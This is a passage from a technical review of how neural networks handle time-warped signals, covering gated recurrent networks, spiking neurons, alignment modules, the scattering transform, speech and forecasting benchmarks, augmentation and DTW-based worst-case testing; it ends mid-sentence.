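To test the theory, Tallec and Ollivier chose a task that is trivial without warping. The network reads a random sequence of characters and must output the previous character. They warped both the input and the desired output by repeating characters. In the uniform version, every character appears the same number of times. In the variable version, each character appears a random number of times, from 1 up to a maximum. The network has to remember the previous character throughout a run of repeats and replace it as soon as a new run begins.

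The networks had 64 units and trained for three passes over 50,000 sequences of length 500. Every test used 10,000 new sequences. The experimenters repeated each setup five times.

| Network | Uniform repetition | Variable repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | clearly worse from moderate warps on | clearly worse from moderate warps on |
| Leaky | perfect | imperfect |
| Gated | perfect | perfect |

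The pattern closely matches the derivation, in which a constant α is enough for a constant speed but a changing speed requires a gate. The gated networks used a single gate per unit rather than a full LSTM, so the LSTM's extra parts cannot explain their success. They did equally well when zeros, instead of repeats, separated the characters.

In these experiments, the training and test data covered the same range of warps. A further experiment trained the networks on warps of up to 50 repeats and tested them on warps of 100 repeats and more. At ten times the training range, accuracy had fallen from 100% to about 75%. Gated networks still did better overall than plain ones, but they lost accuracy faster at eight to ten times the training range. Plain networks had stayed below 80% even within the training range and declined less beyond it. Gated networks therefore learn to recognise the speeds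 in their training data and extrapolate to other speeds with only moderate success.

### Invariance of a class and of a model

Tallec and Ollivier's result is easy to overstate because it concerns classes of models rather than individual models. They call a class invariant to warping if, for every model in the class and every warp, the class contains a model that treats the warped signal as the first model treats the original. The second model may have different weights.

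Suppose a leaky network learns α = 0.5 during training, and the signals then arrive at half speed. A network in the same class with α = 0.25 would handle them, but the trained network still has α = 0.5 and may fail. The theorem does not predict the result of a robustness test, because the test examines one trained network with fixed weights. It implies that training a new network on the slow signals should succeed.

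Gates narrow this difference. Since W, U and b stay the same under a warp, one model could handle many warps if its gate detected the current speed. Tallec and Ollivier mention this stronger form of invariance, and the variable-repetition test supports it, because each test sequence had a new random warp and the same gated network handled them all. However, a gate of finite size can represent only some warps, so the theorem establishes only quasi-invariance. The gate also has to infer the speed from the input so far, which at the start of a slow word may not yet show that the speaker is slow.

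Convolutional filters respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it occurs, so tolerance of shifts is built into the model. Gates do not guarantee a comparable tolerance of changes in speed.

### Changing the clock of a trained network

The correspondence between gates and speeds helps in choosing a forget gate's bias, the constant that the network adds before applying the sigmoid. When a unit's inputs average out to zero, a bias of b gives it a memory of about 1 + eᵇ steps. The customary starting values of 1 and 2 therefore give about 4 and 8 steps, while a memory of 100 steps needs a bias of about 4.6.

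Tallec and Ollivier spread the initial biases so that the units' memories range from 2 steps to the longest delay expected in the data. With this initialization, an LSTM trained to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750 converged seven times faster. On ordinary text, where most dependencies are short, the difference was negligible.

A bias can also be changed after training. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (Hirschi, 2026) does this to forecast how much water dead wood contains, which matters because dry wood feeds wildfires. A twig adjusts to new weather within about an hour and a large log within about 1,000 hours, but forecasters commonly assume that the process is otherwise the same. Weather stations provide plenty of data for sticks with a response time of 10 hours but very little for other sizes, so Hirschi takes an LSTM trained on 10-hour sticks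 and changes its speed.

In the simplest model of this process, the moisture z moves towards a value X that the weather determines:

z(t) = a · z(t−1) + (1 − a) · X(t).

For a stick with a response time of R hours, a = e^(−1/R). If the wood responds s times as fast, a becomes aˢ. An LSTM can imitate this model by setting its forget gate to a and its input gate to 1 − a, so changing the speed requires changing only two biases.

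| Response time | Old moisture kept each hour, a | Forget-gate bias | Input-gate bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.368 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 hours | 0.905 | 2.25 | −2.25 |
| 100 hours | 0.990 | 4.60 | −4.60 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.999 | 6.91 | −6.91 |

Hirschi proves that an LSTM without its usual tanh functions can follow the simple model to any desired accuracy over a finite period, and that shifting these biases preserves the accuracy at the new speed. A network trained on real data is more complicated, so the practical method tries different shifts and keeps those that best fit the few available measurements. These measurements came from wooden dowels in Oklahoma in 1996 and 1997. The forecasts were about as accurate as those from standard ways of retraining a network on new data, although those methods change many more weights.

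This shows how a class differs from a model in practice. The 10-hour network does not adapt to a twig by itself. Someone has to know that the speed has changed and have data to choose the shift. The experiment also does not test a network on warped inputs, because the weather keeps its normal pace and only the response to it speeds up or slows down.

The power aˢ also avoids the overshoot of the leaky formula. If a 10-hour stick responded 20 times as fast, multiplying the hourly change of 0.095 by 20 would move the state 1.9 times the distance to the target. With the power, aˢ = 0.135, so the state covers 86% of the gap. The network still cannot recover events that happened between two samples.

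State-space models, a newer family of sequence models, take steps of this exponential kind. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes the length of each step, Δ, from the input. In the simplest case, a state that follows h′ = x − h for a time Δ becomes

e^(−Δ) · h + (1 − e^(−Δ)) · x.

Mamba sets its step length to Δ = log(1 + eᶻ), where z is a learned linear function of the input. Then 1 − e^(−Δ) is the sigmoid of z, so the step length acts as the gate in Tallec and Ollivier's derivation. The longer the step, the more the new sample replaces the old state. The model can in principle take shorter steps when a signal slows down, but whether it does depends on its training.

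Gates affect training as well as memory. A recurrent network learns that an early event matters by passing the gradient back through every later step, and the gradient can shrink along the way. Sun and colleagues estimated that in an ordinary recurrent network with a sigmoid, it shrinks by a factor of at least four per step, leaving almost nothing after 60 steps. In their network, each step only adds a small change to the state, so most of the gradient remains.

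Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the same effect as a learning rate that depends on the delay. For a constant gate α, Livi writes this rate as a term that is multiplied by α at each step, plus corrections, but the corrections dominate when α is small. If the gradient passes only through the part of the state the network keeps, the exact factor per step is 1 − α. With α = 0.1, a delay of ten steps leaves 35% of the gradient, whereas α¹⁰ would leave one ten-billionth. Slow gates thus help a network learn from a stretched signal, in which related events lie many steps apart.

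### A neuron that keeps pace with its input

Gütig and Sompolinsky found a way for a clock to follow the signal without inferring its speed. They model a nerve cell that receives brief pulses, called spikes, from many other cells. Each spike changes the cell's voltage, which then leaks away over a period called the time constant. The time constant determines how far back the cell's memory reaches. Each spike also briefly opens channels in the membrane, which makes the voltage leak faster. When the input speeds up, spikes arrive more often, more channels are open at once, and the cell's memory shortens.

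The cell's leak rate has a fixed part and a part proportional to the rate of incoming spikes. In the speech model, the fixed part is 10 per second, which gives the cell a time constant of 100 milliseconds at rest. Input typically adds 30 per second, shortening the time constant to 25 milliseconds. At double speed, input adds 60 per second and the time constant falls to 14 milliseconds, where perfect adjustment would require 12.5. At half speed, the time constant rises to 40 milliseconds instead of the required 50. The fixed leak makes the adjustment inexact, so the adjustment works best when input accounts for a large share of the total leak.

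In an artificial test, one neuron learned to separate 1,250 spike patterns into two groups. Each pattern contained 500 spikes over half a second. Errors remained close to zero when Gütig and Sompolinsky randomly compressed or stretched the patterns by factors of up to about 2. Uneven warps made little difference. A comparison neuron with a fixed time constant also made no errors on unwarped patterns, but it made some when the patterns were warped even modestly.

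An artificial ear converted recordings of spoken digits into spikes. Each of its 992 channels fired when the sound in one frequency band rose above or fell below a certain level. A steady sound therefore produces no spikes, much as a constant signal leaves the state of Sun and colleagues' network unchanged. Twenty neurons learned to detect the ten digits, with separate neurons for male and female speakers, and 14 of them made no errors on the test set. Together they got 0.17% of the words wrong, compared with 0.17% for Sphinx-4 and 0.12% for HTK, two established speech recognisers. On a second collection of recordings with unfamiliar speakers and dialects, the neurons' error rate rose to 9.5%, while HTK's reached 21.6%.

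These error rates reflect all the differences between speakers. A more specific test warped the spikes of the digit recordings without retraining the neurons. The detectors for "one" and "four" were insensitive to a twofold warp, and a detector for "seven" was more sensitive but still made few errors. Neurons with shorter time constants, and therefore more input-driven leakage, tended to be more robust, which supports the proposed mechanism. Because the test warped the spikes, not the sound, it did not measure how well the artificial ear handles a change of speed.

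### Undoing the warp first

Speech researchers also built alignment into neural networks in the early 1990s. *Time-Warping Network* (Levin, Pieraccini and Bocchieri, 1991) introduced a neuron that warps its input to match its weights as closely as possible before responding. *Phoneme recognition using time-warping neural networks* (Aikawa, 1992) described five subnetworks, each with a different fixed warp between its input and first hidden layer, and a final layer that combined their outputs.

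In *Time Elastic Neural Networks*, Marteau (2024) returns to the neuron with a built-in template. The neuron fills in a table like that of dynamic time warping (DTW), with the input along one side and a learned reference series along the other. Where DTW takes the minimum of a cell's three earlier neighbours, this design adds them up and multiplies the sum by a number that is larger the better the two samples match. All alignments therefore contribute to the result, as in soft-DTW. The network also learns how much a mismatch matters in each part of the table. Marteau reports good accuracy with few reference series, which reduces the computation.

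The Temporal Transformer Network of Lohit and colleagues is a small network placed in front of an ordinary classifier. It reads the whole signal, outputs a warping function γ, and passes the warped signal to the classifier. The two train together with correct classification as the only objective, so the network learns, without a template, whatever warps make the classifier's task easier.

Lohit and colleagues tested the module on recordings of 45 classes of hand movements, such as pouring juice. They split the six participants between training and testing, so the classifier was always tested on new people. In a second version of the data, each movement ran at a random speed between 0.75 and 1.25 times normal and started at a random point in the window. They made these changes to both the training and test recordings.

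| Classifier | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the module |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 76.17% | 78.43% |
| Convolutional, 16 filters | 76.28% | 80.14% |
| Convolutional, 32 filters | 81.74% | 82.75% |
| Convolutional, 64 filters | 79.10% | 81.32% |
| Convolutional, 32 filters, warped data | 70.43% | 78.26% |

The plain classifier lost 11.3 percentage points under the warps, and the one with the module lost 4.5. Much of this advantage may come from correcting when each movement starts, since the random shifts were as long as the movements. The test also suited the module because empty frames surrounded each movement, and the module could stretch or shrink them to make room for changes in the movement's length. It could not do this if the movement filled the window, because its warps keep both endpoints fixed and so cannot change the average speed of a whole window.

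The module is not guaranteed to find the right warp, because it is also a trained network and may fail on speeds absent from its training data as easily as a classifier would.

Martinez Lopez generates warps differently, treating each moment of the signal as a point on a line, carried along by a current. The current's velocity at each place doesn't change over time, so no point can overtake another and events stay in order. If the velocity is zero at both ends, the endpoints stay fixed. Reversing the current undoes the warp. Martinez Lopez makes the velocity piecewise linear, so exact formulas give both the warp and its gradient, and training needs no step-by-step simulation.

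The thesis compares alignment methods by averaging the aligned training series of each class and giving a new series the label of the nearest average. On a public archive of time-series datasets, the new method was at least as accurate as unaligned averages on 94% of the datasets, and at least as accurate as soft-DTW on 69%. Because this classifier is very simple, the advantage may be smaller for a deep network that has already learned to tolerate some warping.

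### The scattering transform

Mallat's scattering transform has the layered structure of a convolutional network, but its filters are fixed rather than learned. Its tolerance of warps has been proved mathematically, whereas that of gates and alignment modules depends on what they learn.

The filters are wavelets, short oscillations that each respond to one band of frequencies. High-frequency wavelets are shorter and cover wider bands. A layer convolves the signal with every wavelet and takes the absolute value, which leaves a slowly varying record of each band's strength. Averaging this record over time makes it insensitive to shifts, but also discards its variations. A second layer therefore applies wavelets to the record before the averaging and measures how strongly it varies at each rate. For example, tones of 1,000 and 1,010 hertz in the same band produce a strength that rises and falls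 ten times a second, which the second layer detects but the average does not show.

A short wavelet covers only a brief stretch of the signal, within which a smooth warp is almost a plain shift. Warping the signal and then filtering it therefore gives nearly the same result as filtering first and warping afterwards. Taking absolute values preserves this property because it treats each moment separately. The warp thus passes through the layers almost unchanged, and the final average removes most of it.

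*On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (2022) gives a bound for the filtering step. For a one-dimensional signal, the order of warping and filtering changes the result by at most a constant times

max |τ′| · max(1, log(D / max |τ′|)) + max |τ″|,

relative to the size of the signal. D is the largest difference between any two displacements. It appears only inside a logarithm, so even a large displacement adds little if it builds up gradually. The bound requires |τ′| to be at most 0.5, which allows local speeds from 0.5 to 1.5.

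For a whole representation Φ that shifts leave unchanged, Mallat's stability condition has one more term than the one that Andén and Mallat use for audio:

‖Φ(x(γ)) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · (max |τ′| + max |τ″|).

The extra term, the second derivative τ″, measures how abruptly the warp's speed changes and is zero for uniform rescaling. Testers use piecewise linear warps such as window warping, whose speed changes instantly at the corners. The second derivative does not exist there, so the bound does not cover these warps. It can cover a smooth spline with the same range of speeds.

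The transform also never enlarges added noise, because the distance between two outputs is never greater than the ℓ2 distance between the two signals. However, the theorems establish only that some constant C exists, not its value, so a tester cannot calculate whether a 10% change of speed could alter a particular classifier's answer.

The constant also depends on how finely the wavelets divide the frequency range. Andén and Mallat show that for the related mel spectrogram, which averages energy over similar bands, a speed change of ε causes a relative error of about ε times the number of bands per octave. With eight bands per octave, a 1% speed change causes an error of about 8%. Finer bands separate neighbouring notes better but are more sensitive to speed changes.

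Stability also helps the classifier. A small warp changes the output slightly and nearly linearly, so the outputs for slightly warped versions of a signal lie close to a flat surface. A linear classifier can learn to ignore differences along that surface. Andén and Mallat used scattering features with a standard kernel classifier and achieved the best results of the time on one dataset of musical genres and one of speech sounds. These tests measured accuracy but did not separately measure robustness to warps.

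Standard convolutional networks lack the shift invariance that this argument needs, because they often discard samples between layers. Suppose that a layer keeps the larger value of each successive pair, and the network then averages the results. The layer turns (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1), which averages 0.5. Delaying the signal by one sample gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), which the layer turns into (0, 1, 1, 1), and the average rises to 0.75. Mallat's wavelet layers avoid this problem by computing a value at every moment.

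### When speed is informative

Complete invariance to warping is a disadvantage when the answer depends partly on timing. In the network of Sun and colleagues, a flat stretch of signal has no effect, however long it lasts. If a heart recording were perfectly flat between beats, the network would respond identically to regular and irregular rhythms, so it could not detect atrial fibrillation. It would also have difficulty telling "bear" from "pear", which differ partly in timing. More training data could not fix this, because the network never receives the timing information.

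Gütig and Sompolinsky's experiments show two further drawbacks of tolerating warps. The more patterns a neuron has to separate, the less warping it tolerates, so robustness takes up some of its capacity. A network that tolerates warps may also handle timestamp jitter less well. Neurons trained to handle warps had time constants of about 10 milliseconds. When the task changed to patterns in which each spike was randomly early or late, the neurons learned time constants of about 50 milliseconds, which averaged out the timing errors and greatly improved their accuracy.

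Designs that learn how much timing to ignore avoid some of these costs. In one test of Lohit and colleagues' Temporal Transformer Network, the two classes were bumps centred slightly before and slightly after the middle of the window, so timing determined the class. Full alignment would have made the classes identical, but the network's warping module learned to move them further apart. It can do this because two aligned recordings stay aligned if both undergo the same further warp, and the module can apply a different further warp to each class. This could be harmful if the module mistakes one class for another and exaggerates the wrong difference.

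Martinez Lopez analyses pressure recordings from rock drills, in which one fault delays a characteristic dip. The delay is hard to recognise without a recording from a healthy drill, because drills also differ from each other. Aligning every recording to a common pattern could remove the symptom along with the differences between drills. Martinez Lopez trains the alignment and the classifier together, so that an alignment that hides a fault increases the training error. The classifier also receives the average of the reference recordings.

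Another option is to remove the timing from the signal and supply it separately. A classifier could receive an aligned heartbeat together with the original heart rate, or an aligned word together with the warping function that aligned it. It could then recognize the shape at any speed and still take the speed into account. But the classifier as a whole would no longer be invariant, since a warp can change its answer through the timing input.

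## Training and testing on random warps

Gates, alignment modules and wavelets can all help a network tolerate warps, but only testing a trained network shows how well it tolerates them. The simplest test applies random warps to labeled recordings and counts the network's errors. The result depends on several choices that are easy to get wrong.

### Drawing and applying the warps

The tester places knots along the recording and draws a random height for each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The local speed at a knot is e^(s · height), where s sets the strength of the warp. This speed is always positive, so events stay in order. A height of 1 speeds the signal up by the same factor as a height of −1 slows it down. The tester multiplies all the speeds by a common factor to keep the end of the recording in place, then adds them up to get γ.

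The table shows a four-second recording with s = 0.2. The speed is constant within each second to keep the arithmetic simple, but a real test would join the knots with a smooth curve.

| Second | Random height | Speed | Rescaled speed | Moment of the original reached, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.10 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 2.91 |
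| 4 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 4.00 |

The largest displacement is 0.21 seconds, and using the same heights with s = 0.4 doubles it to 0.42 seconds. Keeping the heights the same at every strength lets the tester attribute a change in accuracy to the strength of the warps rather than to new shapes.

*On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (Pandey, Neog and Jajoo, 2025) uses another safe recipe, which draws positive steps from a gamma distribution, adds them up and rescales the total to the length of the series. Both recipes fix the endpoints, so to vary the overall tempo as well, a tester must skip the rescaling and multiply every speed by a single extra random factor.

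The tester should warp the signal before the network's own preprocessing, because a slow speaker's voice is already slow when it reaches the software. Filtering the signal before compressing it prevents aliasing. If the warp can change where the signal ends, it is best to start from a longer recording, because padding can cause errors that look like sensitivity to speed.

The tester then plots accuracy against warp strength, starting from zero. *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications* (2026), for example, tests six speeds from 1.05 to 1.3 times normal. It includes no slower speeds, which is an odd choice for healthcare, where slow speech is likely to matter at least as much as fast speech.

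With 500 recordings and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way. Ten warps of each recording do not make 5,000 independent tests, because the network tends to get warps of the same recording all right or all wrong. Counting how often the predicted label changes also helps, because a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% could mean that 2% of the answers changed, or that many more did and some wrong answers became right.

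### Two controls

Warping a stored signal also interpolates it, which may itself affect the network's output. Reading halfway between samples taken 100 times a second weakens a 30-hertz vibration by 41%, but a 5-hertz one by only 1%. It also averages out some of the sensor's noise. The first control resamples the signal without changing its timing. One way to do this is to apply a warp and then its inverse, which restores the timing but leaves the smoothing. If accuracy falls as much as it did under the warp alone, timing is probably not the cause. This control interpolates twice, so it slightly exaggerates the damage from smoothing.

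Sen, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length in BEDTime, a benchmark in which AI models match time series to verbal descriptions. When they lengthened the series by linear interpolation, language models that read the values as text became less accurate. But interpolation had also added decimal places, which made the text much longer. Multiplying the values by 100 to turn them into whole numbers improved accuracy for every model except one, so the extra decimals explained part of the apparent sensitivity to length. Two models that take in the numbers directly became more accurate as the series grew longer.

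The second control adds random noise to the unwarped signal, scaled for each warped copy to match the ℓ2 size of that copy's difference from the original. This helps show whether the network fails because the timing changed or because it would fail under any change that large. If the network handles the noise but fails under the warp, it has a weakness specific to timing. If it fails under both, the comparison gives little evidence about whether timing is the cause.

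Noise matched in size to a warp's effect can be as strong as the signal itself, even when the warp changes the speed by only 1%. White noise also spreads over all frequencies, while the difference between the warped and original signals lies mostly near the signal's own frequencies. A fairer test makes the noise from that difference by keeping the strength of each frequency and randomising only the phases. This noise has the same size and spectrum as the warp's effect but lacks its coordinated pattern.

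### Spoken digits at half and double duration

In *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, Vishwa Goudar and Dean Buonomano instead used other networks as controls. Their recurrent network, with 2,100 units, receives a spoken digit and then controls a simulated pen to write it. A separate image classifier decides whether the written digit is correct. The sound enters as 12 frequency bands, and interpolating these bands changes the duration without changing the pitch. Every change was a uniform rescaling, so the experiment did not test uneven timing.

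The training data contained one recording of each digit by one speaker, at 0.7, 1 and 1.4 times its original duration. The tests covered durations from 0.5 to 2 times the original. In one control network, training adjusted only the output weights and left the recurrent weights random. In the other, training adjusted the recurrent weights for the writing phase but not the listening phase.

The fully trained network performed best, especially outside the range of the training speeds. Within that range, the network trained only for writing also did very well at new speeds, so training on the sounds mattered most for extrapolation. Another network, trained by ordinary gradient descent, was worse both inside and outside the range, so the result depends on the training method as well as the choice of speeds.

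The random control is less informative because it already gets most unwarped digits wrong, so changing the speed can't lower its accuracy much. In a separate test on unwarped digits from five speakers, the fully trained network got 98.7% right, the network trained only for writing got 71%, and the random network got 20%.

Goudar and Buonomano also compared the networks' internal states. In the fully trained network, fast and slow versions of a digit produced nearly parallel sequences of states. Slower versions moved through their sequences more slowly and took a somewhat longer path, so the network's states still reflected the speed. Because the experiment warps the same ten recordings throughout, it isolates timing well but does not test new speakers at new speeds.

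### Speech recognisers at other speeds

Most current speech benchmarks also use uniform rescaling. They usually report the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, tested speech recognisers at four faster speeds, up to twice normal, and four slower ones, down to half. They ran each series twice, once letting the pitch change with the speed and once keeping it the same. This matters because a recogniser that fails on deep, slow speech may be failing because of the low pitch. Nvidia's Canary was much more sensitive than OpenAI's Whisper to changes of speed, but also to changes of pitch alone, so timing may not explain all of its trouble with speed. On clean English, Canary made fewer errors than the large version of Whisper, 6% against 8%.

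The benchmark's combined scores probably understate the harm done by changes of tempo. Before averaging, Shah and colleagues divide the extra errors from each effect by an estimate of how badly it degrades the sound. The estimate combines two automatic quality measures, with higher scores meaning worse sound. PESQ, which compares the altered recording with the original, gives speech slowed to 0.875 times its normal tempo a score of 81, close to the 86 it gives speech in white noise of equal power. The other measure, which doesn't use the original, gives 18 and 117. PESQ seems to rate a harmless change of tempo as severe damage, much as the ℓ2 distance does, so extra errors at a slightly slower tempo count for less in the average than they should.

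Benchmark results differ on whether changes of speed or noise do more harm. In *PAREDA* (2026), a dataset of research discussions in several accents, playing speech at 1.5 times normal speed raised Whisper's error rate from about 18% to 26% for Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% for Indian speakers. For a related system, CrisperWhisper, the error rate on Indian speakers almost quadrupled, to 17%. White noise raised error rates less. In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), which covers more than 100 languages and dialects, models generally coped better with changes of speed than with noise. One exception was Fun-Audio-Chat, whose performance on dialects fell by 8.8% on faster speech.

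These results are compatible. *PolySpeech-100* changed the speed by only 20% in either direction, and neither benchmark matched the size of its noise to that of its speed change. With weaker noise or faster speech, either ranking could reverse. The second control is meant to prevent this.

Artificially slowed speech is also a poor substitute for naturally slow speech. *Vimarsha* (2026), a benchmark of Indian languages, groups natural recordings by speaking rate. Errors were lowest at 8 to 12 characters a second and rose sharply at slower and faster rates. Below 2 characters a second, even the best recogniser had an error rate of 67.4%. The likely cause is hesitation and long pauses, which uniform stretching does not add. A recogniser that passes every half-speed test could therefore still transcribe these speakers poorly.

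State-space models allow a related test, because their step length can be changed after training. In 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré trained a model called S4 on spoken commands sampled 16,000 times a second. They then doubled the step length and, without retraining, tested the model on commands sampled at half that rate. Accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 98.3% at the original rate. This tests resampling rather than warping, because they adjusted the model to the new rate.

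### Forecasters and general-purpose models

Tests on other kinds of time series often combine warping with another change to the data. In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on six electricity and weather datasets. One of the faults they simulated, the "time-warped shock", adds a spike, burst or brief change of level to the history, then shifts, rescales or unevenly distorts the altered part in time. The correct forecast stays the same, which is appropriate if the fault lies in the recording equipment.

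The median increase in forecasting error was only about 3.7%. The shock and the warp always occur together, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of either alone. The warp is also local, which can leave jumps at its edges. The paper describes a scale above 1 as stretching the event, but its formula speeds up the signal and so compresses the event.

Several forecasters showed no median increase in error, including the simplest, which repeats the last value. That forecaster ignores nearly all of the history, and it had the largest error of the 21 on unwarped signals. A robustness figure is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy on unwarped signals.

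Another fault that Zhao and colleagues tested raised the median error by about 18,000%. It changes the trend, level and volatility as well as the length of the repeating cycle, and it removes blocks of data, so this result is not evidence that forecasters cannot handle warps.

Pandey and colleagues used true warps to study what models represent internally. They fed warped sine waves to Chronos and MOMENT, two foundation models trained on large and varied collections of time series, and used a linear formula to try to recover properties such as the wave's original frequency from the models' internal activity. This worked less well for warped waves than for trends or sudden changes of level. In principle the frequency is recoverable, because a warp with fixed endpoints leaves the number of cycles unchanged. However, ordinary sums of sine waves were also among the hardest cases, so the difficulty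 may have more to do with oscillations than with warping. A more complicated formula might have succeeded, and the experiment did not measure whether warps make these models' forecasts worse.

*From Images to Signals* (2025) examines large vision models that receive time series as pictures. Its tests shuffle the samples, swap the two halves of a series or mask part of it. On recordings of hand gestures, shuffling every sample reduced the vision models' accuracy to 17.1%. Shuffling and swapping are not warps, because they change the order of events.

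Shuffling is still a useful extra check. On spoken Arabic digits, a smaller network without the vision model recognised 48.5% of the shuffled recordings, whereas guessing would give about 10%. It could evidently identify many digits from their values without using the order. A network like this may pass a warping test easily because it makes little use of timing.

### Warped copies as training data

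Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, with their labels unchanged. Augmentation with warps can be used to improve accuracy on ordinary data or to make a network more tolerant of unusual timing. Most well-known results concern accuracy on ordinary data.

SpecAugment, which Google researchers introduced for speech recognition in 2019, warps spectrograms in time and masks random frequency bands and stretches of time. Removing the warp raised the error rate on the harder LibriSpeech test set only from 10.0% to 10.1%, while removing either kind of masking raised it to about 11%. The researchers recommended dropping the warp first when computing power is limited. But they tested on ordinary audiobook recordings, so the small difference is weak evidence about whether training on warped data would help with unusually fast or slow speech.

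Um and colleagues' work on Parkinson's disease is often cited as a success for augmentation. A combination of methods raised their accuracy from 77.54% to 86.88%, so the whole gain cannot be credited to warping.

The broadest comparison is the survey by Iwana and Uchida, who tested 12 augmentation methods with six kinds of network on 128 datasets. Only 12 of those datasets have more than 1,000 training series, which is why generating more is appealing. The survey's recommendations depend on the type of data and the network. For example, some series are outlines of fish traced from images, so "time" is really a position along the outline. There is no reason to expect such data to vary in speed, and a warp could distort the shape that identifies the fish.

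Random warps may also barely resemble the variation in a dataset. *Time Series Data Augmentation for Neural Networks by Time Warping* (Iwana and Uchida, 2020) proposes guided warping, which takes its timing from real examples. It aligns one training series with another of the same class using dynamic time warping, then gives the first series the timing of the second. In one version, the second series is a "discriminative teacher", chosen because it is easy to tell apart from other classes. Guided warping makes the warps more realistic, but it cannot produce speeds that are missing from the training data.

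The evidence on tolerance of new speeds is more encouraging but narrower. Goudar and Buonomano's network generalised from three training speeds to a fourfold range, whereas Tallec and Ollivier's gated networks lost accuracy on warps well beyond those they had trained on. *PAREDA* recommends training on speech at varied tempos because speed did more harm than differences in accent, but it did not test this. Explicit warping may not be the only way to make networks tolerate new speeds. Shah and colleagues attribute Whisper's robustness to special effects, including changes of speed, to the variety of its training recordings, since SpecAugment was the only augmentation used in its training.

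Testers should be careful about using the same generator for training and testing, because a network trained on smooth random warps may learn their particular form. Testing it on sudden pauses, or on warps measured from real pairs of recordings, gives a better idea of what it has learned.

### Warping as a defence against noise

*Improving the Robustness of Time Series Neural Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Time Warping* (Yamashita and Iwana, 2024) uses warping to protect networks from adversarial attacks. This could plausibly work because an attack fits its noise to particular samples, and a warp moves those samples and averages neighbours together. If the noise alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, reading halfway between samples cancels it, while a smooth signal hardly changes. Noise that keeps the same sign over a long stretch would mostly survive.

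An attacker who knows about the defence can look for noise that works across many random warps. A convincing test has to include such an attacker, because a defence that only disrupts a standard attack may look much stronger than it is. A network that uses warping to resist noise still needs a separate test against warps.

### What an average can hide

An average accuracy of 95% under random warps can arise in very different ways. The network might misclassify the same 5% of recordings under every warp and never misclassify the rest, or it might misclassify every recording under 5% of warps. In the second case, if errors are independent, the network will classify only 36% of recordings correctly under all of 20 random warps. Testers should therefore report how many recordings the network classifies correctly under every warp they tried, as well as the average accuracy.

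Running more random trials gives only limited assurance. If none of 300 random warps of a recording makes the network fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of warps from the same generator would do so. Failures are still possible within that 1%, and the test doesn't measure robustness to warps that the generator rarely or never produces.

Random generators often miss the most extreme warps they can produce. Suppose a ten-second recording has 16 equal segments, each randomly 10% faster or 10% slower than normal. The largest displacement, half a second, occurs when the first eight segments are fast and the last eight are slow, or the reverse. Random fast and slow segments mostly cancel, so with the endpoints fixed, the typical displacement at the midpoint is only about an eighth of a second. The probability of eight fast segments followed by eight slow ones is one in 65,536,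 so 1,000 random warps have only about a 1.5% chance of including that pattern. If the network fails only on that pattern, its average score over the random warps will still be excellent.

Zhao and colleagues define both an average risk and a worst-case risk over all settings of a fault, but report averages in their main tables. They place each fault where forecasters are likely to depend most on the data, which makes their test harsher than one with random positions, but they do not search for the worst warp.

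Shah and colleagues' results for noise show that the two kinds of robustness can differ widely. The large version of Whisper was the most robust English recogniser on average under ordinary disturbances, but its word error rate rose by 53.6 percentage points under noise attacks tailored to each recording. The large version of Wav2Vec 2.0, an older recogniser that did far worse under ordinary disturbances, had a rise of only 31.1 points under attack.

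*AI-Guided Learning* (2026) suggests that choosing warps deliberately can change how many errors a network makes. Its playback tool varies the speed of a recording so that listeners can get through it faster while a speech recogniser can still transcribe it. On LibriSpeech, the tool played speech 1.3 times faster on average, and the recogniser made fewer errors than when the same speed-up was applied uniformly. On a second collection, UME-ERJ, it made fewer word errors than even at normal speed. The same recogniser guided the choice of speeds and measured the errors, so the gain may not carry over to other recognisers or to people. But an attacker with access to the network under test could also use that network to choose the timing, looking for the most errors instead of the fewest.

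## Worst-case search and guarantees within a DTW distance

To find the most harmful warp, an attacker can search a dynamic time warping (DTW) ball, which contains every signal within a chosen DTW distance of the original. Researchers have searched such balls for signals that fool a network, trained networks on those signals, and tried to prove that no signal in a ball changes a network's answer. However, signals in a DTW ball can differ from the original in value as well as timing, which makes all of this work harder to interpret.

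### What a DTW ball contains

The table shows three altered copies of the signal x = (0, 3, 1, 1).

| Altered copy | Change | DTW cost | Squared ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3, 1) | delay | 0 | 13 |
| (0, 3.5, 1, 1) | higher peak | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 0, 3.5, 1) | delay and higher peak | 0.25 | 15.25 |

A DTW ball with a budget of 0.25 contains all three but excludes silence, which is at a distance of 11 by either measure. The main argument for the DTW ball is that an ℓ2 ball large enough to include the delay would also include silence.

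The second row shows its main weakness. A higher peak is an ordinary error in value, so a network that fails on this copy has not failed because of timing. In the third row, either change could have caused the failure. A tester can separate them using the alignment path, which shows which original sample each new sample matches. Copying the original values into those positions gives the delay alone, (0, 0, 3, 1). If the network handles this copy correctly, the delay was not enough to make it fail.

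The DTW ball also excludes some warps, because DTW matches only whole samples. In coarsely sampled data, a small distance limit can therefore allow a long delay but exclude one shorter than the sampling interval.

### Why the DTW ball contains the ℓ2 ball

Belkhouja and colleagues prove that, for the same budget δ, the DTW ball strictly contains the ℓ2 ball:

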